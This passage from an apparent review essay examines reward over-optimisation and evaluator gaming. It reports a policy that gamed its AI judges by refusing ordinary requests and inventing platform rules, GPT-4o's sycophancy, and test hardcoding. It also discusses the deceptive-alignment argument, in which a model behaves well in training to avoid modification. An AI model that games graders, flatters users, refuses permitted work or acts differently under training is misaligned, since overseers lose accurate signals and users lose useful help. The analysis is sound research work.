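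In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the smaller policy and gained less from optimisation. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same, although they had expected larger policies to over-optimise faster. One might expect a more capable policy to be better at gaming, so this similarity again points towards proxy divergence, but the evidence is weak because the two policies differ in size by only a factor of five. By contrast, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that in modern systems reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable.

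The KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, but at any given distance the gold reward was the same as without the penalty. Gao and colleagues compare this to early stopping. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Either mechanism could produce this result, since the penalty depends only on how far the answer probabilities move and not on why they move.

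### What the curves show about the cause

Gao and colleagues interpret their coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. They start from the noise formula, which predicts that the gold reward keeps rising with the proxy when the errors are independent and Gaussian. Their gold reward fell, so such noise cannot be the full explanation. They attribute the steady early shortfall to regressional failure. The proxy reward grows roughly in line with d, and the difference between its slope and the coefficient a shows how much of the selection went into noise. They attribute the coefficient b mostly to extremal failure, because optimisation moves the answers away from those on which the reward model was trained. They suggest that causal failure would look much like regressional failure on these curves.

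They did not account for adversarial failure because they thought the models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They added that more capable systems might well be able to, and that the fitted trends could then break down.

The first step of this argument is sound but narrow, since a fall rules out independent Gaussian error and leaves open the independent power-law error that El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied. Only a measured fall below zero, the starting policy's average, would rule out independent error of every kind. The best-of-n formula goes below zero beyond d = a/b, but that is an extrapolation rather than a measurement. Kwa and colleagues' later checks of reward models make heavy tails look unlikely, which supports the extremal explanation with evidence separate from the curves.

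For reinforcement learning, the division between a and b depends partly on the choice of units. Measuring KL distance in bits instead of nats rescales d, and the logarithm then moves part of b into a, even though the policy is unchanged. A quantity that depends on the units in this way can't be a clean measure of regressional failure. The best-of-n formula avoids this problem because rescaling d rescales each of its coefficients separately.

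Best-of-n selection goes "out of distribution" only in a limited sense. Gao and colleagues trained the proxies on answers written by the policy itself, so best-of-n selects from the same general population of answers. At large n, however, it picks answers with proxy scores so high that the training data contain few like them. This still counts as extremal failure, but it results from too little data about rare answers rather than a shift to a new kind of writing.

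Gao and colleagues interpret the decline in b with reward-model size as improving robustness. But the proxies had the same architecture as the gold model, and the largest was half its size, so the larger ones may also have been better copies of it, including its mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models could keep the results from carrying over to human raters.

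The conclusion that the policies were not gaming the evaluator rested on an assumption about what models of that size could do. Nobody looked for knowledge of the evaluator inside the policies or tested whether they behaved differently under another evaluator. The best-of-n comparison makes the assumption plausible, and it is probably right for these models, but the fitted values of a and b would not reveal an error in it.

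### Newer reward models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how the best achievable gold reward depends on the amount of preference data, a relationship Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe neatly.

They first derive a limit from a simple model in which each answer has an independent Gaussian gold reward with standard deviation σ. No policy at KL distance K can gain more than σ√(2K), which is the straight-line rise in d that Gao and colleagues saw at the start. The data impose a second limit. A set of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, so the data can't help anyone find something better than the best of those that suit the prompt. The best of N Gaussian draws lies about σ√(2·log N) above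 the average. If a fraction p of all answers suits a given prompt, the gain is therefore at most

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Beyond a KL distance of roughly log(pM), there is no more information for optimisation to use, so the formula predicts that reward levels off without falling. In their construction, the proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the data, which keeps the average proxy and gold rewards equal under any amount of optimisation. Gold reward can therefore fall only if the reward model scores some poorly understood answers higher than the data justify. This fits the extremal account of b, but it also fits other causes of overconfident scores.

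To test the effect of the amount of data, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and used each proxy to select from n answers, up to 8,192, to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward achieved at any n. With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The peak therefore rises very slowly with more data, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

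The exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness. A linear function of log M explained 99.0% of the variance for the same proxies and fitted slightly better with noisy labels, though √(log M) fitted significantly better for the larger proxies. The gold rewards weren't Gaussian, so the fit extends beyond the cases the proof covers. Aouad and colleagues didn't use human preferences or train a policy. Instead of using reinforcement learning, they reweighted a fixed pool of answers.

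*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also finds that a high proxy reward can accompany a low gold reward. It compares three reward models using best-of-n up to n = 405. The standard Bradley–Terry model gave its selected answers the highest proxy scores of the three, but those answers had the lowest gold scores.

Better reward models lead to better policies. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports chat benchmark scores for policies trained by reinforcement learning with different reward models. The policy trained with an older 27-billion-parameter reward model averaged 34.4, while one trained with a newer 4-billion-parameter model averaged 38.2. These scores were measured only at the end of training, so they can't show whether a policy had been better halfway through.

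### Selection at run time

Best-of-n, now a common way to improve answers at run time, can be tested more cleanly in mathematics, because researchers can check the final answer and don't need a gold model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies ordinary best-of-n to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and finds that accuracy rises and then falls as n grows. The fall is therefore not just an artefact of using one reward model to grade another.

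*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect proxy harder at inference time must eventually lower the true reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that the usual KL formula for best-of-n is only an upper bound, so the horizontal axis of best-of-n curves may overstate how far selection has moved the output distribution from the base model.

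### AI judges and written rubrics

Many developers now use a language model as the judge, sometimes with a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions with rubric rewards reached its highest gold score, 31.2%, around step 240. By step 600 the proxy score had risen to 72% and the gold score had fallen to about 28%. On science questions the gold score fell by 22 points from its peak. Both gold scores were measured on a different set of questions from the training set, so part of the decline may reflect habits that transferred badly to unfamiliar questions.

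Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, followed Gao and colleagues more closely. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before giving a score from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on its scores and used those to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

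Every policy trained with judges that didn't reason ended with a poor gold score, even though most reached the maximum proxy score. Larger judges delayed the fall in gold score and raised its peak, as larger reward models had done in 2022. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

With judges that had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, the gold score kept rising. This was not because they matched the gold judge much better on ordinary answers:

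| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rises |

Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between raters, multiplied by 100. Accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to what happened under optimisation. A judge with the best agreement in the table led to a fall, and one with nearly the worst led to a rise.

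The rising gold scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from the best-scoring policy, trained from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and found the same trick throughout. Asked for an essay on good habits, for example, the policy refused, claimed that a platform policy prohibited such essays, and inserted a line marking the end of its response. It then added a note that the refusal was correct and an invented policy banning exactly what the user had asked for. The gold judge rated such responses highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern.

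The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's outputs to a baseline model's about 90% of the time.

This is close to the adversarial behaviour that Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to produce, and it came from a policy only slightly larger than their biggest. It also departed from the trend in an unexpected way, because the gold curve showed steady success while the answers became useless to the user. The judges trained to copy the gold judge's reasoning probably copied its weaknesses too, so the same bad outputs could score well with both.

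It is less clear whether the policy was gaming its judge, in the sense of acting on knowledge of how it was scored. Text that addresses a grader and praises the answer looks like gaming, and the policy encodes information about what judges accept. But training could have reinforced such text because it happened to score well, even if the policy had no representation of a judge. The gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that training found an effective strategy at that point, but this could have happened whether or not the policy was acting on knowledge of how it was scored.

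*CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies against a reward model that scores behaviour from images. The policies completed their task more often, but one specific kind of failure also became more common. The simulator recorded both directly. Checking only for a falling gold score would have missed the rise in that failure.

### Coded tests

The same separation can occur when the evaluator is a fixed program. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training against coded checks that accept every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Suppose that a policy passes the checks 50% of the time and a fifth of those passes are wrong, so 40% of its answers are correct. If training raises the pass rate to 60% but two fifths of the passes are now wrong, the reward has risen even though only 36% of answers are correct. In general, this happens when the pass rate rises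 but the rate of wrong passes rises by more.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect the problem from the training record without outside information about correctness. The checks return the same results whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so the rewards, outputs and updates would look the same in both cases. They confirmed in a language model that the checks' reward could rise while correctness fell. Their result concerns a coded evaluator, but the difficulty also applies to a reward model, because its own scores can't show where it is wrong.

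### The shortage of human labels

Almost all of these curves use a model as the gold measure. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that human evaluation is expensive and too slow to provide scores during training, so it uses GPT-4o and turns comparisons between different stages of training into a single rating. *RePO* (2025) finds a hump-shaped curve for a method that trains directly on preference data, but measures quality by how often GPT-4 prefers the result.

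The outputs that Liu and colleagues inspected show that when the proxy and the gold measure are both language models, a policy can find a weakness they share, and the results will look like progress. Human raters have weaknesses too, but they probably would not regularly accept an invented rule against essays. Averages may also miss a rare but serious failure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that too much training can make a model wordy, sycophantic or rigid even when researchers detect no reward hacking.

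### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

An update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, was a public example of this in April 2025. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

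A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update combined several changes, including new uses of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their feedback probably increased the sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that each change may have contributed.

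Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the user results. Those results came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they shared a bias with the new reward, much as Liu and colleagues' gold judge shared the weaknesses of the judges trained on it.

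Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong. The episode supports his worry but doesn't show that the thumbs-up data was the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison that removes only that reward.

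It is also unclear whether this was over-optimisation in the sense of the 2022 curves. In those experiments, optimisation against a fixed proxy increased until the gold reward fell. Here OpenAI changed the proxy, and the new mixture of rewards may have favoured flattery from the start of training. OpenAI published no proxy or gold scores from different stages of training, so outsiders cannot tell whether a version from earlier in training would have been better.

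Proxy divergence alone could be the mechanism. If users reward agreeable answers slightly more often, each update makes agreement slightly more likely. This can happen even if the policy has no information about buttons or rewards. Gaming is also possible. The policy could have learned to infer what would earn a thumbs-up and written its answer to get one.

Gaming and proxy divergence are especially hard to separate in sycophancy because the person being flattered is also the evaluator. A policy has to infer what someone wants to hear to flatter them well, whichever mechanism produced the flattery. Evidence that GPT-4o modelled its users would therefore not show that it modelled them as a source of reward. OpenAI's account describes what the model did and which rewards had changed, but reports no test of whether the flattery depended on the model expecting the user to rate it.

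## How gaming works, and what a trained policy needs in order to do it

Economists and computer scientists have built models of gaming in which people know the scoring rule and choose how to respond to it. We can use these models to work out what gaming requires, then ask how much of that a trained policy has.

### Shifting a feature to raise a score

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) describes a statistician who fits a linear formula to unmanipulated data and then publishes it. The people the formula is applied to can then change the data the statistician sees, at a cost.

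Suppose a lender finds that applicants with higher bank balances repay more, and that each unit of balance adds b points to the predicted repayment. An applicant can borrow from relatives for a week, which raises the visible balance by s but does nothing for their ability to repay the loan. The trouble this takes grows with the square of the amount and equals (c/2)s². An applicant whose true balance is x therefore chooses s to maximise

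b(x + s) − (c/2)s².

At a shift of s, shifting further raises the score at a rate of b and the cost at a rate of c·s. The applicant stops where the two rates are equal, at s = b/c, which raises the score by b × b/c = b²/c. With b = 2 and c = 4, the shift is 0.5 and the score is 1 point too high. The cost is 0.5, so the applicant comes out half a point ahead.

The shift does not depend on the true balance x, so it is the same for every applicant. Their ranking stays correct, but every prediction is inflated by 1 point. Raising the slope b to 4 would double the shift to 1 and quadruple the inflation to 4. With several features, the inflations add up. Ridge regression, a standard fitting method that caps the sum of the squared slopes to avoid fitting noise, can also limit this total. If c is the same for every feature, a cap of t on the sum caps the inflation at t/c.

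In the noise model of proxy divergence, the evaluator's errors exist before anybody selects on the score. With gaming, the formula could be exactly right about honest applicants, and the error appears only because applicants respond to it. If the slope were zero, nobody would borrow from relatives to raise their score.

### Fitting a formula that expects manipulation

Hennessy and Goodhart's remedy is to fit the formula as though people had already responded to it. The statistician takes a candidate set of coefficients, works out how far each person in the honest data would shift their features in response, and changes the data accordingly. The statistician then measures the candidate's error in predicting the known outcomes from the changed data, repeats this for other candidates, and publishes the one with the smallest error.

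In the lending example, this leaves the slope at 2 and lowers the intercept by 1, which cancels the inflation. The slope also changes if the cost depends on the size of the manipulation relative to the true value. With a cost of (c/2)s²/x, an applicant shifts by (b/c)x, so with b = 2 and c = 4 every applicant shows 1.5 times their true balance, and a slope of 2 acts like a slope of 3. The right slope to publish is about 1.46, because applicants respond to it by inflating their balances by about 37%, and 1.46 × 1.37 ≈ 2.

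The corrected formula predicts as well as it would on honest data, but applicants still manipulate because anyone who stayed honest would now score 1 point too low. Each applicant therefore bears a cost of 0.5 and ends up with the score they would have received if everyone had been honest. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a planner who counted these costs would penalise large slopes more heavily than the statistician does. Averaging several different formulas also lowers the cost, because it spreads the weight over more features. If one formula has a slope of 2 on the first feature and another has a slope of 2 on the second, their average has slopes of 1 on both, and the cost to each applicant falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

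The correction requires knowing c, and the simple version requires c to be the same for everyone. If half the applicants have c = 4 and half have c = 1, their scores are inflated by 1 and 4 points, respectively. Lowering the intercept by the average of 2.5 leaves the first group's scores 1.5 points too low and the second group's 1.5 points too high, so the score partly measures how easily each applicant can manipulate it.

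Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, estimated how hard it is for people to manipulate different behaviors in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. A phone app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them for changing particular habits. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and the average length of calls was easier to change than its variability. The experimenters then offered rewards of up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use looked like that of, for example, a high earner, and varied how much participants knew about the scoring formula. Disclosing the formula reduced the performance of standard formulas by 23% on average, but that of formulas fitted to account for manipulation by only about 8%. The 23% is a fairly direct measure of how much knowing the formula adds to gaming when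 people already have a reason and some means to raise their score.

### Pass marks

Many rules give a yes or no instead of a score. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. A school could base admissions on the number of books at home, but parents who knew this could fill an attic with unread books.

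Hardt and colleagues model this as a game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant sees it and may change their features at a cost. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features. Acceptance counts as +1 for Contestant and rejection as −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, and Contestant makes the change only if it costs less than 2.

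Suppose a book costs 0.05 and the school wants families who started with at least 61 books. A family will buy up to 39 books to get in, since a 40th would bring the cost to 2. If the school announces a pass mark of 61, every family that started with 22 or more books gets in. If it announces 100, exactly the families it wants get in, but a family that started with 61 has to buy 39 books, at a cost of 1.95, to get a place it already deserved.

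When each state has its own cost, as here, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes as close as desired to the best possible classifier. For costs in general, they prove that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

Hardt and colleagues' Contestant knows the classifier exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops this assumption, so people must estimate an unpublished rule from examples. Hardt and colleagues doubted that secrecy would protect a classifier for long, because outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions. A policy in training is in a similar position. It has no direct access to the reward model, but it receives thousands of rewards that carry information about which outputs score well.

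### Responses that need no knowledge

A prediction can also change behaviour when the people it affects don't know how it works. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, and the larger payments make default more likely even if the borrower knows nothing about the prediction.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) covers all such cases with a map D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that results from using a model with parameters θ. The paper evaluates a model by its performative risk, which is its average error on that data.

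Their example is a biased coin. A visible feature X, which is +1 or −1, shows which way the coin leans. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the prediction changes how far the coin leans, so the true probability of heads is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. A model fitted before deployment has θ = 0.2, but using it changes the lean to 0.24. At θ = 0.25 the prediction matches the lean, so refitting changes nothing and the model is performatively stable. The lowest error comes at θ = 0.33, where the prediction overstates a lean of 0.27. The average squared error there is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable model, because a stronger prediction makes the coin lean further and so makes it easier to predict.

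Strategic classification is the special case of performative prediction in which D(θ) comes from people choosing their best response. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, distinguishes the two by their assumptions. Performative prediction assumes that the data respond smoothly to the model, whereas strategic models assume something about what people want. Another survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), warns against treating performative prediction as Goodhart's law under a new name. The coin example shows that a response to the rule is not enough to establish gaming, because the coin's behaviour changes whenever the rule changes, yet a coin can't know anything about a rule.

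### Gaming and real improvement

People can also respond to a rule in the way its designers hoped. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a hypothetical software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Some applicants find out and contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule has improved the applicants. But if better engineers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise scores without raising skill, and the applicants have gamed the rule. Skill and contributions are correlated in both cases, so the company can't use that correlation to tell them apart.

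Miller and colleagues define the improvement a rule produces as the average true quality after people respond to the rule, minus the average before. If the difference is positive, the rule incentivises improvement, and otherwise it incentivises gaming. Because the definition uses an average, a rule can incentivise improvement even if some people game it.

What people do also depends on what is easiest. Exam marks don't cause knowledge, but an exam still makes students learn if studying is easier than cheating. Miller and colleagues show, in a small model with the same structure, that a score based only on a consequence of quality can raise quality if changing the cause and the consequence together is easier than changing the consequence alone.

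They also prove that any procedure for finding rules that incentivise improvement could be used to work out which features cause which. Designing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as discovering causes. Reward model developers face the same difficulty. They can tell from raters' choices that people prefer longer answers, but not whether a policy that learns to write more will give more useful answers.

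Knowing what the evaluator rewards is harmless in many of these cases. If a policy writes working code because it knows its evaluator rewards working code, it has done what the developers wanted. But this behavior doesn't show what the policy would do with a worse evaluator.

### Four conditions for gaming

These models suggest four conditions for gaming, which a loan applicant meets easily:

| Condition | Loan applicant | Trained policy |
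|---|---|---|
| An interest in the score | Wants the loan | Depends on what training has made it pursue |
| Knowledge of the rule | Has read the published formula | May come from pretraining, rewards or the prompt |
| A means of raising the score without serving the goal | Borrows from relatives for a week | Pads answers, flatters users, edits tests |
| Behaviour that changes when the rule changes | Wouldn't borrow if balances didn't count | Would stop padding on learning that the grader preferred short answers |

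For a policy, the third condition is the easiest to establish, because almost any imperfect evaluator gives some bad outputs high scores. When a policy adds extra words, the nearest equivalent to what an applicant pays for a loan is how unlikely the output was to begin with, especially if developers train with a KL penalty.

That equivalence can be made exact, and it shows how little the formula b/c reveals about knowledge. Suppose the lengths of a policy's answers, in hundreds of words, follow a bell curve with variance σ². The reward model adds b points per hundred words, and the developers penalise KL distance with strength β. Moving the average length by s creates a KL distance of s²/(2σ²), so training maximises

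b·s − β·s²/(2σ²),

and the best shift is bσ²/β. This is Hennessy and Goodhart's b/c, with β/σ² in place of c. If σ² = 1, b = 2 and β = 4, answers grow by 50 words on average and scores rise by 1 point, just as in the lending example. The applicants worked out their own shift, whereas here the training updates found it, and the policy need not represent the reward model at all.

The fourth condition needs a qualification for the same reason. Any policy, even one that has learned only habits, will eventually behave differently if developers change the reward and retrain it. To count as gaming, the behavior must change in response to new information about the evaluator, without further training. The other conditions still matter. A model that can describe its reward model in detail but never acts on that description meets only the second.

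### An interest that training creates

People usually have their own reasons for wanting a high score. In the adversarial case that Manheim and Garrabrant place closest to Campbell's law, the agents also have a goal of their own, and they act in advance to make the regulator's selection serve it.

In what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, the regulator creates the interest. They write this as

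agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's metric.

In the cobra bounty, the metric is the number of dead cobras, and breeding cobras raises it through a causal path the regulator had not considered. In a second version of the effect, the agent doesn't interfere with any causes but selects strongly for high values of the metric, which it now has reason to raise. This produces the same regressional and extremal failures that the regulator's own selection could have produced.

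The developers' metric shapes what a policy pursues, much as a bounty on cobras shapes what people pursue in the cobra effect. But the bounty works because people already want money, and it leaves their other desires unchanged. Training changes the parameters that produce all of a policy's behaviour, so the policy may have no earlier goal that stays fixed while a new one is added. Training could make the policy pursue high scores, the developers' actual goal, or something else that happened to accompany both.

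### Do trained policies want reward?

The basic form of policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, changes the parameters after an answer y to a prompt x in proportion to

r × ∇ log π(y|x).

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes this answer more probable, and the reward r sets how far to move. The reward changes the policy's parameters, but the policy doesn't receive r as an input when it writes the answer.

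In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens the robot's computations about rubbish and bins. It doesn't strengthen computations about the button, because they played no part in producing the reward. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, it may therefore have no reason to press it.

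Turner argues against the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition. He calls a policy a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. The policy need not represent reward explicitly. He limits his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the policy does not plan with a learned model of its environment.

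*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. A trained network might be like the cap, or it might search for outputs that satisfy some objective. If it does search, its objective can still differ from the one used in training. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and both earn full reward until a maze has a blue door.

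Both works use evolution as an example of a process that selects for something without making it the goal of the organisms it produces. Evolution selected organisms for reproductive fitness, but most only follow inherited heuristics, and humans often pursue other things at the expense of fitness.

Hubinger and colleagues differ from Turner in what they expect of more capable systems. They think it plausible that a policy trained for long enough, in varied enough environments, will end up fully representing the training objective. This could happen through internalisation, in which the policy comes to pursue the objective, or through modelling, in which the policy has information about the objective but pursues something else. Modelling leads to what they call deceptive alignment.

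Hubinger and colleagues illustrate gaming with a robot that runs through a grid five times. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The first two runs are training. If the robot goes to B in either one, an update makes it seek A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both, it is not modified and can go to B in the remaining three. This strategy works only if the robot's objective covers later runs, it has some model of what training selects for, and it expects the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as adversarial Goodhart, with training performance as the proxy and performance after deployment as the goal.

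The robot raises its score only because doing so protects something else, much as the loan applicant seeks a high prediction only to get money. So even if Turner is right that policies will not value reward for its own sake, they could still meet the first condition for gaming.

### Replies to Turner

*When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted in response to the essay, disputes how far the argument extends. It cites the pseudonymous writer gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Some of this disagreement is about whether the target belongs to the training algorithm or to the policy it produces. The algorithm can aim at reward while the policy aims at something else, but the two are hard to separate in a system that predicts each plan's reward and carries out the best plan. *Two Notions of a Goal* bases the distinction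 on when learning happens. After its training stops, an agent only chooses actions, whereas people keep learning from feedback while they act.

Language models pose a more serious problem for the 2022 argument. Turner's robot had no concept of reward when training began, so reward could not strengthen any thoughts about it. A language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and exams before reinforcement learning starts, so some of its early answers may involve reasoning about them. If that reasoning helps, training can strengthen it. Turner has since accepted this and now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously. He also maintains that most of what people call reward hacking, such as hardcoding the answers to unit tests, involves finding unintended solutions rather than pursuing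 the reward signal for its own sake.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tries to put the rival views in one framework. Its principle is that training should favour patterns of thought whose behaviour causes training to keep them. Reward-seeking fits this description, but so do other motives. A follow-up, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), describes three families:

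- Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or something close to it such as being deployed, as an end in itself.
- Schemers pursue the same things as a means to some long-term goal.
- The remaining policies have a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce well-rewarded behaviour.

All three can earn close to the maximum reward, so reward alone can't determine which of them training produces. The argument for fitness-seekers is that they have one simple goal that applies everywhere, so training strengthens it in every environment. Schemers share this advantage but also need to work out that scoring well serves their long-term goal. That extra step may weaken if training never uses it. According to a comment on *Physics of RL*, a post that models this kind of competition, reasoning about reward might help a policy stumble on good strategies and carry what it learns from one environment to another,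 but the advantage depends on whether such lessons transfer.

These arguments are about what training might favour, and they don't establish how often it does. They do suggest that asking whether a policy wants reward is too narrow a test for gaming. A policy that wanted above all to stay deployed would normally raise its score, but would give up reward whenever a lower score made deployment more likely.

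*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) counts a policy as reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards affect what it does. This makes reward-seeking easier to test, because it doesn't matter whether the policy values reward for itself or as a means. The definition is close to the second and fourth conditions for gaming combined, and the paper's experiments found that this sensitivity grew during a training run of OpenAI's o3. The result is evidence against the broader claim, sometimes drawn from Turner's essay, that trained policies ignore what graders reward. It doesn't refute Turner's own claim, because a policy can follow a grader's preferences without meeting his much stricter definition.

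### Three places where knowledge of the rule can sit

The score can rise reliably only if some part of the training setup contains information about what the evaluator accepts. That information can be in different parts of the setup, and padded answers show how much its location matters.

A preference for long answers may exist only in the training loop. In best-of-n sampling, for example, only the selection step favours long answers, so if developers remove the reward model, the next answer has an ordinary length. Reinforcement learning starts similarly, with a reward model that scores long answers higher and a policy that has not yet changed.

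After many updates, the policy's learned behavior also reflects the information. If developers then remove the reward model, the policy will keep padding its responses, but it has no stored fact about a grader that it could revise.

Finally, the policy may represent facts about its evaluator, such as that graders tend to prefer long answers. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways it could learn them. Training can build up this knowledge in small pieces, because each piece helps the policy score better, or the policy can pick it up while running. They suggest that an agent forecasting technology stocks might learn about its own situation from the data on AI it receives for the task. The policy need not understand the training algorithm, as long as it has some model of the pressure it is under. A policy with this knowledge can change its behaviour as soon as it learns something new about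 the grader, but only if it has some reason to act on it.

The views above give different verdicts on these cases. Most of them don't use the word gaming, so the table gives the nearest equivalent in each:

| | Only in the training loop | In the policy's habits | Represented as facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues: gaming | Yes, if training counts as the agent and the score rises without the goal | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, if the score rises without the goal |
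| Hubinger and colleagues: adversarial Goodhart | No | No, if the policy has no objective of its own | Yes, if the policy scores well to serve a different objective |
| Turner: reward optimisation | No | Only if the habits reliably favour reward over the task | Only if the policy reliably favours reward over the task |
| Redwood Research: fitness-seeking | No | No, if the habits are rote | Yes, if the policy pursues reward or something close to it |
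| Højmark and colleagues: reward-seeking | No | No | Yes, as far as the facts affect behaviour |

The first row is a stretch, because Miller and colleagues assume that individuals choose how to respond to the rule. Still, their test depends only on what happens to the score and the goal, so it would classify a policy that pads its answers out of habit the same way as one that pads them to raise its score. The test can't separate gaming from proxy divergence in a policy, since in both cases the score rises without the goal improving.

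If gaming means behaviour that occurs because the agent models how it is scored, then a policy is gaming when it uses the facts it represents about scoring to raise its score at the goal's expense. Information in the training loop never counts as gaming by the policy. Rote habits count as proxy divergence.

However, Redwood Research points out that a policy can pursue reward without working out how to do so each time, because it can reuse most of the reasoning. The test is whether its behaviour carries over to new situations as though it were pursuing reward, so a policy that never mentions graders could still be gaming them. Conversely, a policy might seem to adjust to its evaluator when it has only learned separate habits. For example, it might pad its answers to benchmark questions and keep its answers to casual ones short, because training rewarded each habit in its own setting. Testing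 it with an unfamiliar kind of grader would reveal this, since it would have no habit to fit. Højmark and colleagues add that one model may rely on simple habits in ordinary chat and reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training, so whether it is gaming can depend on the kind of prompt.

A policy's knowledge of its evaluator can also change during training. A policy might begin padding its answers because it reasoned that graders like long ones, earn reward for this thousands of times, and end up padding with no trace of that reasoning. By then it would be acting from habit rather than gaming its evaluator, though its answers would be the same. The reverse is also conceivable. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a policy could examine its own tendencies, notice how well they suit some purpose, and infer what training had selected it for, though they think this might take a much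 more advanced system.

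## Experiments on policies that learn about their evaluator

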